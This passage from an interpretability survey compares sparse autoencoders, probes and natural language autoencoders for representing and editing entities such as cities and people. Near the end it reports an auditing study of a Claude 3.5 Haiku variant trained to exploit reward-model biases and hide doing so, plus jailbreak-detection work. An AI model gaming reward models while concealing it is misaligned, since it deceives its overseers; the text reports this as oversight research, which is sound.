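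The disadvantage is that the method always returns a direction, because any two sets of prompts differ in some way. The direction depends on the comparison prompts. Suppose that prompts about Boston add three perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the activations, for "city", "United States" and Boston itself. If the comparison prompts are about unrelated topics, subtracting the averages leaves all three vectors, and their sum has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with Boston's own direction. If the comparison prompts are about ten other American cities, the shared vectors cancel and the similarity rises to 0.95. An SAE feature has no comparison set, so its direction may include the shared vectors whether or not the researcher wants them.

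## Tests of separating an entity from related concepts

A direction for Boston may also contain "city" and "United States". This matters in practice if changing one concept also changes others. For example, if a researcher makes a model place Paris in Japan and the model then also answers that Parisians speak Japanese, the intervention has changed more than the country.

### Moving Paris to Japan

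Much of the evidence on such side effects comes from *RAVEL*, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024). It covers five kinds of entity, including cities (3,552) and Nobel laureates (928). Each kind has several attributes, which for cities are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The researchers use only entities and prompts for which the model usually gives the right answer.

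To change the country of Paris without changing its language or continent, they proceed as follows:

1. Give the model a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activations at the last token of the name.
2. Give it an unfinished sentence about the country of Paris and pause at the same layer and the last token of "Paris".
3. Replace the part of the activations thought to hold the country with the same part from Tokyo, and keep the rest.
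4. Let the later layers run. The model should now answer "Japan".
5. Make the same replacement in sentences about the language and continent of Paris. The model should still answer "French" and "Europe".

To test an SAE, researchers encode the model's activations for both cities, copy the strengths of a chosen set of features from Tokyo to Paris, and decode the result. The model itself produces the copied values, so this avoids the extreme strengths used in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. The combination is still unnatural, since no text produces a representation of Paris with Tokyo's country.

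The benchmark gives two scores. Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the new value for the target attribute. Isolation is the share after which another attribute keeps its old value, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two:

Disentanglement = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

Suppose the model answers "Japan", "French" and "Asia". The cause score is 1, the isolation score is ½ because one of the two other attributes changed, and the overall score is 0.75.

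An overall score of about 0.5 means no separation, because changing nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, while replacing everything gives at best a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. The isolation score also helps detect a problem that Chen and colleagues found when they transferred changes between questions: most of the effect was a push that both questions shared. For example, a swap that makes every word associated with Japan more likely would produce "Japan", but also "Japanese".

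### SAEs against trained directions

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the part to swap in Llama 2 7B. The table gives overall scores in per cent, averaged over all five kinds of entity. One column covers entities that were not in the method's training data, and the other covers entities that were, but in new sentences.

| What the researchers swap | New entities | New sentences |
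|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Single numbers in the residual stream | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Single numbers, also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Learned directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned directions, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The "neurons" in the paper are single coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons of an MLP block. They are therefore a weak baseline, but the SAE scored lower than they did. The results are not evidence for or against entity cells.

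The best methods learn directions from the swaps themselves. If x_P and x_T are the activations for Paris and Tokyo, and u₁ to uₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activations are

x′ = x_P + Σⱼ (uⱼ · (x_T − x_P)) uⱼ

This moves Paris to Tokyo's position along the k directions and leaves it unchanged along the others. Training adjusts the directions until the swap produces the right country. The version in the last row of the table also trains them so that the swap doesn't change the other attributes. For most attributes, this family of methods scored best with 512 or 2,048 directions out of 4,096. So "the country" in this experiment is a large part of the space, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge feature is a single unit.

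The SAE failed differently on language and country. When the researchers tried to change a city's language, the language changed in only 5% of cases, while the other attributes stayed the same in 92%. When they tried to change the country, it changed in 70% of cases, but the other attributes stayed the same in only 40%.

This was not a strong SAE, though. It had 16,384 features and was trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of entity. The researchers chose features using a classifier that predicts the attribute, without using the results of any swaps, so they may have picked features that track the country without affecting the answer. They also left out the reconstruction error, so the model lost some information before any swap.

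Some attributes were harder to separate than others with every method. All five methods trained with labels had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but they could separate language from continent. Some of the overlap comes from the wording of the answers. Many time zone names begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so changing the continent easily changes the first word of the time zone too.

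Separation also improved with depth. The best method's isolation score for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Before layer 8, the directions it found did not work well on new cities. This fits the idea behind the early entity cells of Qwen2.5-7B, although the two studies used different models.

### A score of 73 that may mean nothing

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a smaller version of the test with SAEs that other researchers had released. They used 40 cities with one-token names and only two attributes, country and continent. For every kind of unit, they trained a mask that decides which units to swap. These are the results at layer 5 when the aim was to change the country and keep the continent:

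| Units | Country changes | Continent stays | Average | Correct after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers in the residual stream | 97% | 49% | 73% | 100% |
| OpenAI's SAE | 88% | 53% | 70% | 88% |
| Bloom's SAE | 79% | 48% | 64% | 77% |
| Two SAEs from Apollo Research | 66% | 22% | 44% | 83–84% |
| Learned directions | 98% | 91% | 94% | 100% |

The last column shows how often the model still knew the facts when its activations passed through the SAE without any swap. Reconstruction error therefore explains part of the SAEs' poor results, particularly for Bloom's. It can't explain the Apollo SAEs' results, which are much worse than their scores in that column.

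Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the SAEs struggle to match the single numbers. But the single numbers probably don't separate country from continent either. The mask swapped 88% of the numbers to change the country, and the continent stayed the same in 49% of cases. It swapped only 12% to change the continent, which took the new value in 46% of cases.

If somewhat under half of the pairs of cities share a continent, swapping everything and swapping nothing would give very similar results. A complete swap from Paris to Rome changes the country but leaves the continent the same only because both cities are in Europe. With such pairs in the test, the score to beat is nearer 73 than 50, and OpenAI's SAE doesn't beat it.

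The learned directions clearly separate a city's country from its continent. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because it means that GPT-2 Small represents the two separately enough to change one without the other, although every country implies a continent. However, the same 40 cities appeared in the training and test swaps, so the directions may work less well on other cities.

### Scores for newer dictionaries

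SAEs have since done better on this test. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a suite of eight measures and applies it to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained a mask to choose features for both cause and isolation. Directions trained with labels scored 0.87 in their setup.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a score of 0.706 for one of Google's public SAEs with about 65,000 features. Its cause score was 0.676, which puts its isolation score at about 0.74. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an SAE. If doing nothing scores 0.5, these SAEs improve on it by a little over half as much as the trained directions do.

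The scores of 48.6% and about 71% are not directly comparable, because SAEBench tests only three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates, and leaves out the hardest ones. Dropping the years of birth and of the award would have raised the SAE's original score on laureates from 48.2% to 53.5%. Better feature selection and better SAEs presumably account for much of the rest of the increase.

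Karvonen and colleagues got the highest scores with Matryoshka SAEs. Scores also rose as more features were active per token, even beyond 400, whereas researchers usually aim for 20 to 200. They suggest that too much sparsity forces several concepts into one feature. This would make it harder to get features that are both easy to interpret and easy to change separately, because interpretability scores were often better with fewer active features.

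Two other results complicate the picture:

- *C²R* (2026) describes a training method that reduces feature splitting and absorption, but the score on this test stayed about the same.
- SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, instead of its activations, score notably lower, according to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025). The Apollo SAEs in the GPT-2 test also had this kind of training.

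Reducing splitting didn't help, possibly because the mask can select a whole group of features, so an attribute split between ten features can still score well. A high score on the benchmark therefore shows only that some set of features separates country from language, not that one feature stands for the country.

When Chanin repeated the test with five random seeds on the same SAE, the overall score was stable, with a standard deviation of 0.001. This stability does not show that the test measures the right thing, and Chanin could not check it against artificial data with known features because the test needs a real language model.

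### What can be moved from one laureate to another

The Nobel laureates are the benchmark's only named people. These are the original results for laureates who were not in the training data:

| Attribute | SAE: changes | SAE: others stay | Best trained directions: changes | Best trained directions: others stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 64% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| Field | 54% | 43% | 58% | 87% |
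| Country of birth | 49% | 40% | 28% | 89% |
| Year of award | 1% | 80% | 4% | 84% |
| Year of birth | 1% | 80% | 2% | 85% |

Attributes with few possible values, such as gender and field, were the easiest to transfer, and the facts that best distinguish one laureate from another were nearly impossible. The best method did better in new sentences about laureates who were in the training data, with 27% for the year of the award and 12% for the year of birth.

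The model may have a general direction for "physicist" but store a birth year as a fact about one person, with no common pattern to learn. Or the birth year may be stored elsewhere, since the swap affects only one layer and the last token of the name. Either way, high scores for gender and field don't show that researchers can isolate an individual. Moving "physicist" from Marie Curie to a novelist changes what the model represents about the novelist, but doesn't show whether the model has a separate unit for Curie.

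### Editing a name

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose a task in which the name itself changes. As in *From Correlation to Cause*, the sentence describes John giving something to Mary, and the model, here GPT-2 Small, has to supply her name. Earlier work had found that the model uses three pieces of information: the name that should come next (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of them comes first. Parts of the model represent two or three of these at once, so an edit to one can easily disturb the others.

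To find out how well a dictionary built with labels could do, the researchers made one by subtracting averages. The vector for Mary is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the right answer, minus the average over all sentences. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they subtract Mary's vector and add Anna's. With an SAE, the equivalent edit removes one feature and adds another. An edit counts as correct if the model's next token is the same as when the researchers insert the real activations from a sentence with the new name.

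Correct answers alone would not prove separation. An SAE with about 100,000 features could have a separate feature for every combination of the two names and their order. Swapping one feature would then replace everything the model represents about the sentence. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

SAEs of the original design did much worse than the dictionary built from labels. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to it, especially when the researchers chose the features that best produced each edit instead of those whose labels matched the names. An SAE with random, untrained directions did much worse, so training had produced useful features.

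But these SAEs were trained only on sentences from the task, and the TopK ones had three active features, the same as the number of attributes. SAEs of the original design that were trained on general web text did worse still. A second experiment also suggests that SAEs trained on general data are harder to use. It used stories about a child who loves one animal and one sport, and SAEs trained on the small model's ordinary training data. Replacing two to eight features changed the animal or the sport less effectively than using the vectors built from labels, although it hardly affected the other attribute.

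The study also found that SAEs can fail to learn features for one name because of another name in the same activations. In one attention head that uses both names, the best SAE had a matching feature for 85% of the names that should come next, but no SAE had one for more than 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the vectors for the other names, the SAEs found more features for the repeated ones. If this also happens in general dictionaries, a person could lack a feature because the same activations represent someone else more strongly.

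However, "Mary" in these sentences is only a word for the model to copy. The name isn't tied to a profession or country, so successful edits here provide little evidence about whether a real person can be separated from related facts.

### Facts that should change together

Some side effects of editing a fact about a real person are desirable. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, studied methods that change one fact in a model, usually by changing its weights. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's club to Inter Miami, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should change too. Cohen and colleagues called such consequences ripple effects and wrote tests for about 5,000 edits, based on six criteria. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

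| Criterion | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Combination with facts about the new sibling | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Combination with facts that lead to Prince | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Other names | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
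| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The three editing methods, tested on five models, could usually change the fact itself but did poorly on most of the criteria. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worst on the two kinds of question that combine the new fact with another one. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better, while edits to frequently mentioned entities led to more logical errors. That is a problem for work on famous people, who are the most likely to have their own unit.

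An edit can spread too little or too far. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes separate lines of research on the two problems. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that the unwanted changes come mainly from correlations between the model's internal representations. If so, editing one fact also affects others whose representations point in similar directions, even if the facts have no logical connection.

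The two benchmarks can score the same answer differently. In the swap from Paris to Tokyo, a model passes if it places Paris in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French. Cohen and colleagues discuss moving Rome from Italy to France and count the language spoken in Rome among the facts that should change.

Which answer is better depends on the purpose. Someone correcting a fact in a model wants the facts that depend on it to change too, while someone studying how the model stores facts wants to change one at a time. The disagreement also affects how to interpret a low isolation score. If a model infers a city's language from its country, changing the country will change the language, even if the two have perpendicular directions. Country and language may therefore be hard to separate because of this inference, not because their storage is entangled. Inference can't explain why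 latitude and longitude are hard to separate, because neither implies the other.

### Removing a person or a topic

Removal is a harder test than editing, because nothing replaces what the researcher takes out. The standard procedure with an SAE, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, has three steps:

1. Discard features that fire often on text the model should still understand, in this case Wikipedia.
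2. From the rest, select those that fire most often on the unwanted topic, here dangerous biology.
3. Set the selected features to a negative value whenever they fire.

A good result is a large drop in accuracy on questions about dangerous biology and little change on other subjects. Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available tests of this kind, so the results cover a single topic. The first step would also cause problems if the target were a person. A feature for Einstein also fires on text about physics, and the model should keep its knowledge of physics. Features that fire for Einstein but rarely on physics text may be only a small part of what the model uses to represent him.

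*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) applies SAEs to individuals. Its method, SCALPEL, trains an SAE to contrast what the model should forget with what it should keep. The paper tests this on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Several of the authors to be forgotten shared features. The paper does not determine whether these features capture real similarities between the authors or cause unwanted interference.

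Sharing does no harm if the aim is to remove all of those authors from the model. It becomes a problem when the aim is to remove one entity and keep another, as with the neuron that Madrid shares with Atlético de Madrid. Invented authors may also be easier to remove than real people, since a model learns about invented authors from a small set of questions and answers, but about real people from thousands of texts that also mention their colleagues.

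SCALPEL changes the model's activations each time the model runs, without deleting anything from its weights, so the information returns if someone switches SCALPEL off. *Neuralyzing the Trace* therefore claims selective unlearning only while the intervention is in place.

Other methods remove knowledge by retraining the weights, and studies of these methods show more clearly which other knowledge is damaged. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after unlearning. The answers that worsened most were those whose internal representations were closest to the forgotten material.

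A simple model shows why. Suppose a model predicts a number as w · x, where x represents the question and w is a list of weights. To make it forget the answer to question x_f, one changes w in the direction that increases the error on that question, which is a multiple of x_f. If the change is c x_f, the prediction for another question x_q changes by

c (x_f · x_q)

For vectors of equal length, a question with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the forgotten one changes 60% as much, and one with a similarity of 0.02 changes 2% as much. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves more careful versions of this result for linear and logistic regression. Language models are far more complicated, but *What Should LLMs Forget* reports the same pattern.

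*UPCORE* (2025) tested a model that unlearned one Wikipedia topic at a time. Unlearning damaged the model's other knowledge more when the questions about a topic differed more in the model's activations. This could make it hard to remove a person without damaging other knowledge, because a biography can cover childhood, politics, marriage and sport. *UPCORE* drops outliers from the material to be forgotten, which protects other knowledge but could leave some facts about the person in place.

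*What Should LLMs Forget* trains the model more heavily on the nearby facts it should keep. For a real person, someone would have to decide which facts to keep. To remove Barack Obama but keep Michelle Obama, the model has to retain that she was First Lady, but a complete answer to "whose wife is she?" would name him.

### Is overlap a defect?

One view is that some overlap is unavoidable, because a person's profession, country and associates make up most of the information a model has learned about them. If physics, Germany and fame were removed from a representation of Einstein, it might no longer represent him.

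This resembles holism, the philosophical view that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models fit this view. They place words with similar meanings close together, and a word's neighbours matter rather than its exact position. Two models with different numbers of dimensions can therefore capture the same meaning.

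SAE features seem to support a rival view, that meanings are built from simpler parts. "King" might consist of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". If so, the overlap between two people would be the parts they share, and one could remove "physicist" from the concept of Einstein and leave the rest. One argument for this view is that an SAE rebuilds activations by adding features, so the features must be parts of the meaning.

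Grindrod rejects this argument with an analogy. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable and could be reassembled into words, but they would not be parts of the words' meanings. Grindrod adds that actual features are mostly too specific to be basic parts, and that large dictionaries have more features than the language has words. On this account, features belong alongside words in the network of related meanings. The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature fit this description, but absorption could also produce some of this closeness, so the neighbours are weak evidence that the bridge's meaning consists in its relations.

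The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the most extreme opposing view, atomism, which holds that a word can have its meaning whatever other words mean. If the same is true of representations of people, a model could represent Einstein without representing physics, and any overlap between the two would come from how they are stored, which a better model or dictionary might avoid. Grindrod concedes that SAEs suggest something like atomism, since a dictionary is a flat list of features with no stated relations between them.

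Fodor also raised an objection to building meanings from parts that applies directly to subtracting directions. If "red" consists of "colour" plus something else, it should be possible to say what that something else is, but there seems to be no sensible answer. Subtracting the direction for physics from the direction for Einstein gives another vector, but the arithmetic doesn't show that this vector means anything. An experiment could test whether it does by steering the model with this vector and checking whether its output still mentions Einstein rather than some other famous German.

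The results so far show that some pairs of attributes can be separated and others probably can't. Researchers changed a city's country and kept its continent in over 90% of cases, but five different methods all failed on the same pairs of attributes.

A model can connect two concepts without giving them overlapping directions, by having one activate the other, so holism about meaning doesn't imply that interventions must have side effects. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, yet researchers could replace the Texas features with California features. Einstein's connection to physics could work the same way, with an early unit that identifies him and later layers that retrieve his profession. The overlap would then appear only in the later layers, where the model has already collected facts about him.

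To judge whether removing an entity does too much damage, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* compares a model after unlearning with one trained from the start without the unwanted examples, and counts only the additional errors. A model trained without text about Einstein would probably be slightly less accurate on questions about relativity, so the same loss after unlearning is legitimate. If the unlearned model also failed on questions about Max Planck, the method would have removed too much. This comparison takes a lot of compute for a large model, but it doesn't require defining what "Einstein" means.

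The answer may also differ from person to person. A model has enough facts about Einstein to distinguish him from other physicists even without his profession. It may represent someone like the minor racing driver only through a combination of general units, in which case there may be nothing separate to remove.

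## Comparisons with untrained networks, repeated training and simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces features from any activations, including those of an untrained network. A feature that looks like a concept may therefore come from the text or the SAE rather than from what the model learned. Researchers have checked for this by applying SAEs to untrained networks and by training the same SAE more than once.

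### Features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of these models:

- the trained model
- the model at the start of training, with its original random weights
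- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights
- the same, but with the trained vectors for the tokens left in place
- the trained model with new random noise in place of a token's vector each time the token occurs

The last version is a control. No token looks the same twice to it, so its features should have no consistent meaning.

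The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They then gave it each description with texts in which some tokens were marked, and asked whether the marked tokens were the ones that fire the feature. The language model did little better than guessing on the control. But the descriptions of features from the random-weight models often scored about as well as those from the trained model, especially in the larger models. Several measures of reconstruction quality were similar too.

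One possible reason is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector. If the input is a sum of a few concept vectors, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives x₁(Ww₁) + x₂(Ww₂). This changes the directions but not the strengths, x₁ and x₂, so an SAE can still recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make activations sparser, but they did not establish which effect matters more.

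The features did differ in how many tokens they responded to. The researchers measured this by entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random-weight models. So single-token features appeared without training, but features that respond to many different words generally required it. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a good description score doesn't show that the model learned the feature, not that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

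### Why names are at particular risk

Entropy does little to distinguish features for named entities from features for the tokens in their names. A feature for Albert Einstein would fire mostly on the token "Einstein", so it would have low entropy, as would a feature that detects only that token. A language model would probably describe both as "references to Albert Einstein" and score well with that description. An SAE could find the token-only feature in a network with random weights.

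Invariance tests can distinguish the two because they vary the tokens and keep the entity the same. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights to give similar activations to the English name of the Golden Gate Bridge, its Greek name and a photograph of it. The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to all three, so it must reflect something the model learned. The same is true of the neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that ranked first for both "FBI" and the agency's full name. Templeton and colleagues report no such tests for the Einstein and Thatcher features.

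It is also useful to run the opposite test, which keeps the token and changes the entity, for example from Lincoln the president to Lincoln the car. Researchers could also train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and run the same tests on that SAE's best feature for the name. Only the improvement of the trained model's feature over this baseline would be evidence of learning.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the SAE at random values, instead of randomising the model, and found that these SAEs stayed competitive with fully trained ones. They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version of the paper, three of four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the individual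 features are right. However, when Makelov and colleagues edited names in GPT-2 Small, an SAE with random directions did much worse than trained ones, so random baselines come closer to trained SAEs on some tasks than on others.

### Training the same autoencoder again

An SAE starts training from random values, and different starting values can lead to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in these values. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other to maximise the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by the pattern it detects and pairing by the direction it adds gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

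Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP block of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so a clear label doesn't mean that a feature will reappear in another dictionary. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its counterpart in the second dictionary fired on single characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages.

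Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the older type of sparsity penalty, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, overlapped more than TopK SAEs. But the Claude dictionaries are far larger than any in this study, which should reduce their overlap.

A later study found that features were more reproducible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The smaller dictionaries probably explain some of the difference from the earlier results.

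Removing the unstable features from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fire. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. A feature that detects part of a name's spelling may therefore be less likely to reappear than one that represents the person, though neither study reports a separate figure for names.

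The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three dimensions, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so by the usual threshold the two runs have no features in common.

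This ambiguity should matter less for people who are rarely mentioned together. If the first three directions stood for three such people, the first dictionary would need one active feature for each person. The second would need two and would still get the activations slightly wrong, so training should favour the first.

Rarity is probably the greater problem. The stable features in GPT-2 fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Most names are thousands of times rarer than that. If a person's name is just frequent enough for a dictionary to have a feature for them, whether a particular training run learns it may depend on chance.

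Until a feature has reappeared in several runs, "a feature for Einstein in this dictionary" is a safer description than "the model's Einstein feature". Repeated training can also improve the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

### Probes and prompts

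Someone who only wants to know whether a text is about a particular person may not need an SAE. The usual alternative is a linear probe, which works like the classifier in sparse probing but uses all the activations. An SAE probe instead uses the strengths of features, often of only a few.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with baselines in difficult conditions, where they thought SAE features might have an advantage. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines. SAEs seemed good at spotting misleading patterns in datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

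Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply. The hardest test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, along with harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

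A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not separate the training examples, and although about 20 features together could, they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

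The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing this result along with others on probing, steering and unlearning. They still consider SAEs useful for some purposes. In this project, for example, they had used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

Harmful intent is a vaguer concept than a named person, so a single feature might do better on a person. But a linear probe for a named person is also easy to train, because anyone can collect texts that mention the name. Like a feature, such a probe can learn the token rather than the person, so the positive examples need to include "Honest Abe" and the negative examples need to include the city of Lincoln.

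*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. For its examples, a language model writes answers that bring in a concept, if possible without copying words from the concept's definition. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs on both tasks, and the best way to steer was to ask for the concept in the prompt. Prompting will therefore usually work better than an SAE feature for getting a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. However, the experiments with the bridge feature were meant to show how the model represents the bridge, and prompting provides no evidence about that.

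The steering result is disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applied AxBench's ratings to Gemma 2 9B, using topics from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and concluded that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The choice of feature may explain part of the disagreement, because a feature with a fitting label can have little effect on the output, as was the case for the "primary" feature in Gemma 2.

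### Finding concepts nobody asked about

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. *Position* (2025) grants that SAEs may be less effective when researchers start with a concept, but argues that they are powerful for finding out which concepts are there. For example, the Lakers feature fired on the sentence about Kobe Bryant, whereas a probe would have detected the Lakers there only if someone had already thought to train one.

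The Anthropic researcher Sam Marks objected to the DeepMind experiment on different grounds. Even if an SAE separated all of a model's concepts perfectly, a probe restricted to a few features might not work better on new jailbreaks. The experiment would then test whether classifiers should depend on few concepts, not whether the SAE had found the right ones. The DeepMind side replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because it suggests they had not found the right concept. On either view, the result provides little evidence about whether a feature for a particular person is genuine.

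In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find out why a model behaved oddly. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. Its training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The altered model had learned to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

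Access to SAE features did not reliably help the agent. The SAE was trained only on generic text, and it had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents. This suggests that SAEs can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, but mainly if those concepts are common enough in the SAE's training data. However, the experiment covers only one hidden aim, and the researchers were comparing the SAE with their own method.

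### Describing an activation in words

That method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), has no dictionary of features. It consists of two language models, both based on the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h in place of a token's vector and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
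3. Training adjusts both so that ĥ comes closer to h.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't measure whether the description is true. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "London" for activations about Paris and "Paris" for those about London. The reconstructor would learn the swap, and the score would not drop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage private codes like this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting from that style. They also found that translating the descriptions into French lowered the score only slightly. This is evidence against a code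 that depends on exact wording, but not against swapped city names, which would still be swapped in French.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct activations from false descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which the initial summaries contained only implausible statements. After training, 99.3% of the NLA's statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as a normal NLA. Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes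 classified the same activations better.

Changing the description and observing the model gives better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit and related words with a mouse and mouse-related ones, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, though the steering worked only about half the time. As with SAE features, this shows that the vector affects the output, but not that every statement in the description is true.

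Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use two weaker checks. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more often true, and deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

### Naming an entity that has no feature

An NLA can write any name, so it doesn't need a feature for each entity. In the experiment with the altered Claude model, the NLA's descriptions sometimes included the name of the invented Oxford study, even though the NLA's training text never mentioned it. The SAE had no feature for the broader concept. Agents with access to the NLA could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data.

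This doesn't quite show that the activations contained the study's name. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had the same knowledge of the invented documents. The activation might have meant only "known biases of reward models", and the verbaliser might have added "Oxford" from memory. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from NLAs trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models.

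NLAs are also least reliable about names. In one example, for a text about Korean historical records, the NLA mentioned a specific historical source that didn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and recommend reading the descriptions for their themes.

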